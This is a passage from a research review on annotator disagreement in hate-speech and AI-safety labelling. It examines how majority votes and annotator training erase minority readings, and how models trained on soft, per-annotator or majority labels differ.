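*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses groups of annotators to separate differences in reading from noise without repeated labels. Its statistical model assumes that each group has one true answer for each item, and that a member who is paying attention always gives it. The model estimates every group's answers and how reliable each annotator is. In simulated data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, it recovered most of the minority's answers even when the groups often disagreed. Older methods, which assume a single true answer for everyone, got more of the minority's answers wrong as disagreement between the groups increased.

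The simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes, but real people may not. If a woman disagrees with most other women about a post, a model that groups annotators by gender will treat her label as noise, even if she considered it carefully. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than the simulated ones. Their method can preserve readings that a group shares, but not readings that are unusual within every group the researchers defined.

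### Following the same people through training

The evidence so far describes disagreement at one point in time, or how it changes between guidelines. To find out what training removes, researchers would have to follow the same annotators through it. In the Myanmar project of Nkemelu and colleagues, for example, annotators agreed on 68.75% of posts before their first feedback session. The formula from the constructed example gives stable differences on about 12% of posts if the annotators' self-agreement was 75% at the start, and 29% if it was 95%. Estimating how many differences in reading the feedback could have removed therefore requires measuring the annotators' self-agreement as well as their agreement with each other.

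*How Annotation Trains Annotators* followed changes in people's perspectives as they practiced annotating, not as they were trained. In a more direct experiment, annotators would label a set of posts twice and explain their answers, and researchers would then train a randomly chosen half of the annotators. Afterwards, everyone would label the posts again, once by the project's criteria and once by their own view. The untrained half would show how much people's answers change without training. Researchers could then show the trained annotators the labels they had changed and ask why.

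An annotator who changes her label after training might say that she had missed a word or misunderstood the rule, in which case training corrected an error. She might say that the discussion persuaded her and her reading changed. Or she could say that she still finds the post hateful but knows the project doesn't count it as hateful, in which case her reading has disappeared from the labels although she still holds it.

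## Which labels go missing when disagreement is driven to zero?

Suppose ten annotators read a post that alludes to an old insult against a minority without naming the minority. Three notice the allusion and label the post hateful, while the other seven label it not hateful. A project can remove this disagreement by taking a majority vote, or by training its annotators until all ten answer "not hateful". Both methods produce the same gold label, but after training the project has no record of the three dissenting answers unless it kept the earlier labels, whereas a vote leaves them on file.

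Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels of detail at which projects release their labels. For this post, each level would contain the following:

| What the project releases | After a vote without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final label only | "Not hateful" | "Not hateful" |
| Share of each answer | 30% "hateful" | 0% "hateful" |
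| Each annotator's answers, without names | Three "hateful" answers, and how the same three people labelled other posts | Ten "not hateful" answers |
| Each annotator's answers and background | Also whether the three belong to the minority | Ten "not hateful" answers from people of known backgrounds |

Before training, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, and afterwards all 45 do. The project therefore reports perfect agreement, although the original disagreement can no longer be recovered from its labels.

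Training can also push the labels the other way. If a trainer explains the allusion and all ten annotators then answer "hateful", most of the seven may have switched because they now understand the allusion. But if one of them already understood it and considered the post harmless, the labels no longer record that reading.

Chance can also remove a reading. If 30% of all possible annotators would notice the allusion and a project assigns three at random, the probability that none of them notices it is 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The probability that the majority label is "hateful" is only 22%.

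Researchers who compare groups of annotators rarely follow them through training. Their studies show how people read content before they are trained to agree, and so which readings training might remove, but not how many it does remove.

### Labels that lose the vote

Majority votes can leave out the same people repeatedly. Prabhakaran and colleagues took three existing datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, and compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators for sentiment. Each annotator's own label counted towards the majority, so these kappas may overstate how well the vote represented them.

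Some of these annotators were probably careless. The researchers checked the sentiment data to see whether the vote also favoured particular groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is only about a fifth as large as the typical spread among individuals. The reported test also implies 2,390 cases, but the dataset has 1,481 annotators, so the p-value of 0.03 may be unreliable.

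Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, report a similar gap in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of offensive and ordinary posts. White annotators, who supplied 80% of the labels, opposed the final label 12.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Black annotators. Annotators who identified as Native did not fit this pattern, with a rate of 7.5%, but they supplied just 550 labels.

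Both sets of findings concern only aggregation. The researchers compared individual labels with the result of a vote, which they could do because the outvoted labels were still on file.

### Harm that outsiders miss and harmless speech they condemn

The people a comment is about may notice a harm that others overlook, or see that an alarming remark is harmless. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) found examples of both. A contractor recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool judged whether each of 25,500 news comments was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers had picked two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups.

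On average, the pools' toxicity ratings hardly differed. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4.5% higher than the control pool's. If the control pool called 20% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call 20.7% toxic. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, but its odds of seeing a threat were about 40% higher.

These averages conceal much larger differences on individual comments. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average rating was at least one point away from the control pool's on a four-point scale. The gaps ran in both directions about equally often and so largely cancelled out. The following comments had some of the widest gaps:

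| Comment | Control raters who called it toxic | Raters from the group concerned who called it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that a news story didn't mention that the killer was black and the victims white, and ends "Jus' sayin'" | None | All five (African American pool) |
| Says sarcastically that a man is "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" | All five | None (African American pool) |
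| Calls homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour | None | All five (LGBTQ pool) |
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" | Four of five | None (LGBTQ pool) |

If a project trained all its annotators to answer as the control pool did, its dataset would label the first and third comments harmless and the second and fourth harmful. Training them to answer as the other pools did would reverse all four labels. Neither dataset would show that anyone had disagreed.

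The examples show what kinds of label are at risk, but not how common those labels are. Goyal and colleagues chose them from the 100 comments with the largest gaps. With 25,500 comments and only five raters per pool, chance alone could produce a few very wide splits, since two groups of five people from the same pool would sometimes differ by a full point.

Before they started, all the raters took a 50-question screening test. They saw an explanation for each question they got wrong and had to reach 75% accuracy. But the researchers deliberately left ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the test, "to avoid asserting correct answers for these cases". The pools therefore shared a basic standard, but no one had told them how to read the comments they were most likely to disagree about.

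### Images that trained raters considered safe

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a newer dataset that allows a comparison between trained raters and a demographically mixed group. It reuses 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts from an earlier project, in which five raters trained in safety policy had labeled each image safe, unsafe or unsure. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people through Prolific, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each image was rated by 20 to 30 of them on a five-point scale of harm.

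The trained raters, by majority vote, passed many images that the mixed group considered harmful. This happened most with images showing bias or stereotypes, and less with violent and sexually explicit ones. Recognising a stereotype often depends on cultural knowledge, so we would expect a mixed group to notice more of them.

This doesn't show that training caused the misses. Rastogi and colleagues have no demographic information about the trained raters and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of policy knowledge and cultural background. The two groups also answered different questions. The trained raters applied a policy, while the mixed group said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The comparison used the higher of each person's two scores.

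The choice of images also makes the trained raters' judgment look worse than it would on a typical batch. The researchers favoured images that people disagreed about, and among those, images that the original submitter had called unsafe but most trained raters had not. By the paper's counts, a majority of trained raters had called about 53% of images in the earlier collection unsafe, but only 24% of those in DIVE.

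The same counts show how much a researcher could recover from the trained raters' individual labels:

| How many of the five trained raters said "unsafe" | Images in DIVE | Majority vote | Is there an objection on file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 366 | Not unsafe | No |
| One or two | 393 | Not unsafe | Yes |
| Three or more | 241 | Unsafe | Not needed |

For the 393 images in the middle row, the loss comes from aggregation, and anyone with the individual labels can reverse it. The 366 images in the first row look like the post that all ten trained annotators labelled "not hateful". But nobody recorded what these raters thought before training, and they may never have seen any harm in the images.

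### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for their group among themselves, to show pride or camaraderie. Annotators outside the group may label posts that use the slur this way as hateful. A common remedy is to ask members of the group to label the posts, on the assumption that they will know how the word is meant and agree with one another.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested that assumption with the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here a slur against gay men). They collected about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing datasets, and selected 100 texts for each slur. They recruited annotators through the professional networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Of the 54 people who signed up, 21 finished, nine for the b-word and six for each of the other slurs. The researchers gave the annotators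 no training, to avoid biasing their answers.

Annotators were asked to judge whether each slur was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. They also imagined that the author belonged to the group concerned and said what kind of reclamation the post showed, if any. Finally, they decided whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, once on the assumption that the author belonged to the group and once on the assumption that the author did not. Agreement was low on every question, as these alpha scores show:

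| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author doesn't? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The score of −0.06 may be misleadingly low, as kappa can be when one label is rare, because annotators may have largely agreed that outsiders' uses of the n-word should be reported. The other low scores are harder to explain that way. All annotators gave the same answer about the kind of reclamation for only 3–7% of posts, and in nearly all of those they saw no reclamation.

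Some of the disagreement came from missing knowledge. One post used the b-word for women and said they badly wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose albums include *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Several posts used the f-slur in its British sense of a cigarette. A trainer could explain such references and slang without overriding anyone's considered view.

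In other cases, people had settled but different views about a word. The researchers interviewed seven annotators. One, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as reclaimed by gay men who are not trans. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only members of the group it targets should use it. Another interviewee said that a post without context "could be nothing or hate speech".

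A project that recruits only members of the targeted group can therefore still erase readings if it trains them to agree. Annotators trained to report every ambiguous use will condemn in-group speech, while those trained to allow every one will miss abuse. One post in the study reads "I'm a big black b\*tch and I love it!" Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, scored it 0.55 above the share of annotators who would report it if the author belonged to the group.

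A single label also can't record an answer that depends on who wrote the post. For posts containing the n-word or the f-word, annotators tended to want fewer reported if the author belonged to the group the word targets. Someone who would allow a post from a gay author but report it from anyone else has a clear and consistent reading. If the only labels are "hateful" and "not hateful", that person has to guess who the author is, and the guess looks like an opinion about the post.

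Chance and colleagues argue that the disagreement is not annotator error. Their interviews support this for some annotators, but each person labelled each post only once, so some answers may have been slips. The sample was also small, and the participants moved in AI research circles. Some spoke English as a second language, and the researchers do not claim that the participants represent their communities. The study does show that annotators from the same group can still disagree.

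### Sarcasm and coded insult

Checking for offensive words isn't a reliable way to identify insults. Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 texts from each of three toxic-language datasets by answering three questions about each text. The "strict" label depended on whether the text contained an offensive word. The "relaxed" label allowed for implied insults. A third label recorded how the text would come across if its author belonged to the group it mentioned.

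In the sample from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the strict and relaxed labels matched for only 59 of 100 texts. So the same annotators could reach a different result on two-fifths of the texts, depending on whether they went by the words or the meaning. In the sample from another dataset, Jigsaw, which contained few offensive texts, the labels matched in 95 cases. The exercise was small, with at most five people labelling each text, and all the annotators were the paper's authors.

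Annotators may find it hard to stick to a rule that judges text only by its words. Arhin and colleagues mention a sexual joke that compares a girl to a washing machine. They say it contains no toxic words and readers have to infer what it implies, yet they labelled it offensive even under the strict rule. Training annotators to apply such a rule more consistently would probably raise agreement, but jokes like this one would be labelled harmless.

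Annotators can also make the opposite mistake and condemn harmless posts. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) searched four datasets of harmful language for features of posts and annotators associated with higher or lower ratings. In one dataset, posts with many words for moral or behavioural failings got lower ratings for offensiveness. The researchers read these posts and found that many were ironic or objected to someone else's views. An annotator who had learned to react to such words would make this mistake.

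Raters can disagree about sarcasm without making an error. The five control raters who marked the "not brown enough" comment as toxic may have missed that it mocked a prejudice, or they may have understood the joke and still found it rude, in which case their label would fit the definition of toxicity they had received.

### Degrees of harm

Yes-or-no labels discard differences of degree. Suppose five annotators rate posts for harm from 0 to 4, and all of them give a sneering remark a 2 and a call for violence a 4. If the project counts every rating of 2 or more as harmful, both posts get five "yes" labels. If one annotator gives a third post a 1 and another gives it a 2, their ratings differ by only one step but are converted to opposite labels.

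A project can lose the degrees between yes and no when it chooses its answer options, or when it converts detailed ratings afterwards. If annotators only ever answered yes or no, their individual labels won't show those degrees, even if the project kept every one.

DIVE kept more of this detail, and its raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately. A randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's with a probability of 0.55 for harm to oneself but only 0.52 for harm to others, where 0.50 would mean that neither tended to be higher. For Black and White raters, the probability fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Asking people to judge on behalf of others therefore narrowed the gaps between groups without any training. A project that asks only about harm to others will collect less evidence that its annotators react differently.

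### "This can be read either way"

An annotator may understand a post and conclude that it supports two readings. Most label sets don't include that option, so the annotator has to choose a side. If ten people all consider a post ambiguous and choose at random, they may split five to five. Five people who are sure the post is hateful and five who are sure it isn't would produce the same labels. Training all ten to choose "not hateful" would erase the first group's shared uncertainty and the second group's five firm judgments that the post is hateful.

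An "unsure" option doesn't fully solve this. In DIVE, people who chose it for their own view of an image had to say whether they couldn't make sense of the image, lacked the cultural context, or had another reason, which they had to write out. Someone who saw two equally good readings would have had to use the last option. RuleSafe-VL, which lets annotators mark a case as underdetermined, comes closer to recording this judgment.

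A majority vote may remove uncertainty that annotators have recorded. Arhin and colleagues, who annotated texts themselves, could answer "undecided", and they gave "why Arabs lose wars" as an example of a text that is hard to classify without context. But because they settled the final labels by majority, no more than 3 texts in any sample of 100 ended up as "undecided". This loss, too, comes only from aggregation.

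### Why a group average can't replace a person's reading

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring something about an individual from the average of a group. A project would make this mistake if it filled in a missing person's label with the average label from women or Black annotators, even if people from different backgrounds do read posts differently.

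*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much demographics explain the variation in the labels that people gave the same text in three datasets, including DICES. No single trait, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of this variation. Pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

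These numbers are compatible with real differences between groups, because people in the same group can also disagree a great deal. Suppose 40% of women and 30% of men would call a certain post offensive. Two women then agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²) and two men 58% of the time, for an average of 55%. A woman and a man agree 54% of the time. The groups differ by ten points in how often they see offence, but same-group pairs agree only one point more often than mixed pairs. With two groups of equal size, a gap of 3.1 points in agreement would require a difference of nearly 18 points in how often they see offence.

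The group average is also a poor guide to any one person. In this example, the best guess for a woman is "not offensive", which is wrong for 40% of women. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when language models predicted labels. Information about an annotator's background brought little or no consistent improvement in predictions of individual answers. It did improve predictions of the share of a group, or of all annotators, who would find a text offensive, because individual differences largely cancel out in such averages.

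In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict 2,614 people's labels for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Including each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but including an ID number unique to each person improved them much more. Demographic information gave almost no benefit for people who hadn't appeared in the training data. It had helped mainly with annotators whose unusual combination of traits identified them much as an ID number would.

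An annotator's background may matter more for some posts than for others. In two of their datasets, Maurer and colleagues found no trait that predicted ratings by itself, but they found combinations of traits and wording that mattered. In one dataset, older annotators' ratings depended more on whether a comment contained hateful words. In another, women may have given higher ratings to posts with slurs related to prostitution. They warn that taking a vote would hide such differences. However, when they split the annotators of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the patterns appeared in both, so a project can't assume that a pattern from one set of annotators will hold for another.

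Narrower groups don't solve the problem either. The most cohesive group in DIVE, Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreed with one another more than with everyone else (0.33 compared with 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale), but they still disagreed about many images. The rules that Oesterling and colleagues fitted to group majorities also leave out disagreement within each group.

In the example of the ten annotators, suppose all three who noticed the allusion belonged to the minority. Once training has changed their answers, a researcher who knows their background could see that the post is worth asking other members of the minority about. But the researcher couldn't tell from their background that these three had found the post hateful, or whether a fourth member had read it and seen nothing wrong.

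## What happens to models trained on standardised labels?

A classifier learns only from the labels a project has kept, so no machine learning method can recover readings missing from them. If the project still has the dissenting answers, researchers can choose how much of the disagreement to show the model, and most of the research concerns that choice. None of the studies below compares models built on labels from before and after annotator training, so they provide more evidence about how useful disagreement is to a model than about what the model loses when annotators are trained to agree.

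### Three ways to learn from ten answers

A classifier reads a post and gives a probability that it is hateful. While learning, it receives a penalty for the gap between that probability and a target, and adjusts itself to reduce the penalty. The usual penalty is called cross-entropy:

penalty = −[t × ln(p) + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the model's probability and *t* is the target. Suppose three of ten annotators call a post hateful. If the project keeps one label per post, it uses the majority's answer, so *t* is 0. If it keeps the distribution of answers, known as a soft label, *t* is 0.3.

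| Model's probability that the post is hateful | Penalty with a single label | Penalty with the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Suppose 30% of annotators judge a post harmful and the rest judge it harmless. Training on the single label "harmless" pushes the model to be as sure as possible that the post is harmless. If the model is trained on the distribution of annotators' labels instead, the penalty is lowest when it predicts exactly a 30% chance that the post is harmful.

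Researchers can also give the model a separate output for each annotator, an approach often called perspectivist. Three outputs then have a target of 1 and seven a target of 0. If all ten outputs always gave the same probability, their average penalty would be the same as when training on the distribution. But the outputs can differ, so the model can learn that these three people object to a certain kind of allusion and predict that they will object to the next one.

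Even single labels preserve some disagreement, because similar posts don't all get the same majority label. In the earlier example, where 30% of annotators would notice an allusion and three annotators vote on each post, the majority says "hateful" 22% of the time. A model that can't tell such posts apart will learn to give them about a 22% chance of being hateful, compared with 30% if it learns from the distribution of votes. Once every annotator has been trained to answer "not hateful", all three methods push the model's estimate towards 0%.

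### Where the errors fall

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared the three methods on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not sexist. They had detailed guidelines, and each got at least 95% of the hidden gold items right. They still split two to one on 34.1% of the comments, which the researchers call contested.

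Much of this disagreement seems to reflect stable differences between annotators. When annotators saw 96 comments again in a later batch, they repeated their own label 93.4% of the time, while two annotators agreed on about 77% of comments. By the formula for repeated labels in the constructed example, stable differences would account for about three-quarters of the disagreement, or less if the repeated comments were easier than the rest.

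The researchers trained two small Arabic language models on the labels and prompted a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. With single labels, these models' answers differed from the majority's on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones.

This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models misread the contested comments, since one in three of the annotators' own labels on those comments also differs from the majority. The errors that the researchers examined by hand included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist. In 14 of these cases, one annotator had labelled the comment sexist, so the models' answers counted as errors even though they matched that annotator's label.

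Other errors went against all three annotators, and they differed between the models:

| | Small models trained on the labels | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that were false alarms | 42–58% | 71–86% |
| Labelled sexist when no annotator did | 12–14% | 18–23% |
| Labelled sexist when all three annotators did | 78–80% | 93% |

GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modesty, such as a comment that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. The small models missed sexism that contained no open insults, such as the claim that a wife's duty is obedience. Yet their macro-F1 scores were close, at 0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.771 for the better small model. Macro-F1 balances false alarms against misses for each label and averages the results across labels.

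To see whether a model had learned the amount of disagreement, Bazaid and Zubiaga used the Manhattan distance:

distance = 2 × |share of annotators who said "sexist" − share the model predicted|

A model that predicts a 0% chance of sexism for a comment that one of three annotators called sexist is 0.67 away from the annotators' actual split. For the small models, this distance averaged 0.508 when they were trained on single labels, 0.486 when they were trained on the distribution of annotators' labels, and 0.470 when they had a separate output for each annotator. Only four of 16 comparisons with single-label training showed a clear improvement in distance, and none showed a clear change in how well the models matched the majority label.

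Training on label distributions mostly moved the models closer to the annotators on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones, as would happen if the models had become less certain about everything. They had not learned which comments divide people. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the small models were less certain about the contested one 58–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59–60% for a simple model based on word counts.

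### When keeping disagreement does not help

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo report a more negative result in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). They used HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained BERT, a small language model, in the same three ways.

| | Single label | Distribution | Each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
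| Accuracy on posts with full agreement | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about posts on the border between hate and offence | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come during annotation, because no training method restored the model's accuracy on disputed posts. But accuracy here means matching the majority label, which is a poor test of whether a model has preserved minority readings. The model with separate outputs also averaged the outputs for 106 annotators to produce its answer, which, as they acknowledge, can erase what it had learned about a minority. The change in confidence is more informative. The model trained on single labels gave much higher confidence to its wrong answers on posts that had divided the annotators.

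By contrast, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, found large gains across 40 datasets in 18 languages. They grouped annotators who tended to agree and gave the model one output per group. On hate speech, this raised the average macro-F1 from 61.2 with majority labels to 73.9. Part of the gain probably came from majority-label models that failed to learn. On isiZulu hate speech, the majority-label model scored 21.0, about what a model would get by giving every text the same answer, while the model with separate outputs scored 89.7.

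Modelling each annotator separately often worked less well than modelling groups, partly because some annotators had labelled few items. Of the eleven annotators for Nigerian Pidgin, one supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Even when a project keeps an unusual reading, there may be too few examples for a model to learn it easily.

The Learning with Disagreements shared task, a research competition, is a fairer test because it scores models against individual people's answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams tried to predict the spread of answers to each item, each annotator's own answer, or both.

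Predicting individual annotators' answers was hard when a dataset had many annotators. In the irony dataset, which had 506, the winning team got 28.9% of individual answers wrong. Always giving the most common answer got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that. Results were much better on the two datasets with only four annotators, partly because the leading systems could use the annotators' written explanations.

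The three best teams overall first predicted each person's answer and then combined the predictions to estimate the spread. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second, report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this works well with large language models. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a great deal, while demographic information made almost no difference. To predict a particular reading, a model therefore needs labels that people gave while they still expressed it. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show that models can predict the answers of new annotators.

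### Errors that voting cannot remove

Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, used a simulation to find out how different kinds of annotation error affect a classifier. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer generates many random datasets from fixed assumptions. Here it generated sets of 1,000 documents, a fifth of which truly belonged to the target category, and five simulated annotators who made three kinds of error:

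- random errors, such as occasional lapses of attention
- individual systematic errors, such as one person's tendency to overlook a certain cue
- joint systematic errors, which all the annotators share

At the same level of agreement, measured by alpha, joint errors reduced the accuracy of the labels most and individual systematic errors reduced it least. The biases of five people who lean in different directions tend to cancel out, but a bias that all five share does not, and their high alpha doesn't reveal it.

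Training annotators can replace their individual errors with shared ones. Suppose five annotators label 100 posts. Fifty are easy, and the rest fall into five groups of ten. A different annotator mislabels each group: one misses sarcasm, another misses coded insults, and so on. If the trainer also misses sarcasm and teaches all five to label exactly as the trainer would, all five will mislabel the ten sarcastic posts.

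| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each annotator labels correctly | 90 | 90 |
| Agreement between any two annotators | 80% | 100% |
| Posts the majority labels correctly | 100 | 90 |

Before training, when one annotator makes a mistake, the other four outvote it. After training, all five miss the same ten sarcastic attacks, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to miss such attacks too. If the project tests the classifier on posts that these annotators labelled, it won't detect the problem. Oschatz and colleagues warn that a flawed sample can produce high test scores in this way, because projects usually take their training and test data from the same source.

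Training doesn't always have this effect, since a trainer who recognised sarcasm would have made every label correct. In McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment on job appraisal, teaching raised agreement but not accuracy, which suggests that something similar can happen with real people. Oschatz and colleagues themselves list insufficient training as one cause of joint errors.

The simulation also assumes that every document has one correct label. When annotators instead have different readings of a document, training can lead them all to adopt the trainer's reading by the same process, but there is then no correct label to use in checking whether the majority's labels have become worse.

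### What consistent labels make easier

A platform that has chosen a rule wants its classifier to learn that rule. If half its annotators count attacks on a nationality as hate and half don't, the classifier will be trained on nearly identical posts with opposite labels and learn to make uncertain predictions. Once the annotators are trained to apply the rule, their labels match it, and the classifier can learn where the boundary is from fewer examples. Oschatz and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 before a project uses its labels to train a model.

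Consistent labels also make it easier to tell a good model from a worse one. Suppose one model applies the rule correctly to 95% of posts and another to 85%. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, the models score 77% and 71%, so the ten-point difference shrinks to six. If only 5% are wrong, the models score 90.5% and 81.5%, a nine-point difference.

Belay and colleagues report that models generally scored higher on datasets whose annotators agreed more, but they caution that the datasets differed in size. A high score on consistent labels can also mean the task has fewer hard cases.

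Some projects obtain consistent labels by discarding every item that annotators disagreed about. The labels may look as clean as those of trained annotators, but the model is never trained on the difficult items. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, measured the effect on Turkish tweets by testing models on tweets with full agreement and on a wider set that also included tweets on which a clear majority agreed.

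| Tweets the model learned from | Macro-F1, full agreement only | Macro-F1, wider test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Full agreement or a clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All tweets, with the mildest label when the vote tied | 90.6 | 82.2 |

A model trained only on undisputed tweets did well on undisputed tweets but much worse on the wider set. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller amount of training data. Adding the disputed tweets to the training data even helped the model sort undisputed tweets into hate and no hate. A project that trains its annotators keeps the difficult posts in the dataset, which is an advantage over discarding them, but its model learns only one answer for each.

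### Language models as annotators

A project can take standardisation further by giving a language model a written policy and having it label everything. Because one model does all the labelling, the project no longer has to get many people to agree on one reading. The model can also use definitions that Berlin and Swanda consider too long for a person to keep in mind. But any systematic tendency in the model becomes a joint error, because it affects every label. Running the model several times and taking a vote would remove random variation but not the tendency.

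Using several different models restores some variety, sometimes more than human annotators show. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), different models labelled descriptions of rituals for features such as synchronised dancing. Pairs of models agreed with an average kappa of only 0.233, compared with 0.573 for human coders. A project that uses one model gets more uniform labels, but a different model could have produced quite different ones.

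*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models differ from people mostly on texts that people also disagree about. In studies where human coders were fairly reliable, the average agreement of 13 models with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people, so disagreement between models might help identify contested posts. Variation within one model seems less useful. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates of how annotators would split identified contested comments about as poorly as the word-count model did.

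Using a single model to label content can favour some annotators' readings over others. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of comments and with a third on 73%. The first two called about 54% of comments sexist and the third only 35%, so the model's labels would favour the stricter readings. But a model that flags many comments will agree more with people who flag many, so this doesn't show that it flags them for the same reasons.

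*AltRA-Test* tested whether models could replace human annotators on the safety ratings in DICES. Four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only Gemma-3-12B passed within each of 13 demographic groups. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna each failed among Latinx raters. The dataset has only 123 raters, and all three failures came from the same Latinx raters, so the result needs repeating with more people.

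*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares content moderation labels from various models with those from demographic groups to find which groups each model is closest to. It reports a mismatch with some groups across models and tasks, although the closest groups differed between models in one comparison. Switching models may therefore change whose readings the labels reflect without making the labels more representative.

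Asking one model to answer as different people has not yet reliably restored the missing readings. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) gave Llama 2 descriptions of annotators and asked it to label hate speech as they would. Its labels tended to converge on patterns from its training text, and the personas did not correspond directly to the human annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, eight examples of each annotator's labels. Compared with simply asking whether a comment was sexist, its predictions of individual answers improved for Saudi and Egyptian annotators, but its error rate for Moroccans rose from 20.6% to 23.7%. The Moroccan annotators also differed most from one another in how often they called a comment sexist.

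## When should annotators be held to one reading, and how can the others be kept?

Language models can't yet reliably restore readings that annotators have stopped giving, so a project has to decide before training annotators whether it will need those readings. The argument for one standard is strongest when labels affect what happens to other people. It holds that a rule should treat people alike, that outcomes shouldn't depend on who happened to label a post, and that people should be able to inspect and contest the rule.

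### Treating like cases alike

If two people post the same joke about immigrants and a platform removes only one copy because different moderators reviewed them, the person whose post was removed has a fair complaint, whether or not the joke is hateful. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that similar cases should be treated similarly.

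The objection is that every written rule has gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can only approximate a clear answer for every item. Berlin and Swanda gave four annotators the full text of a safety standard to apply to 392 conversations, and they still disagreed. Three of the four didn't flag a conversation about piracy that the standard covered, apparently because they felt piracy isn't really a crime. They also split one to three on a conversation in which the user wanted a persuasive article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The standard covered the glorification of hate but not genocide denial. Training could correct the answers about piracy, but the standard would have to be extended before annotators could be trained on genocide denial.

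Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how often principles leave the decision to annotators. They used two datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers, and 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured. In about 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so an annotator had to decide which mattered more. The researchers also measured how often annotators went against principles that agreed:

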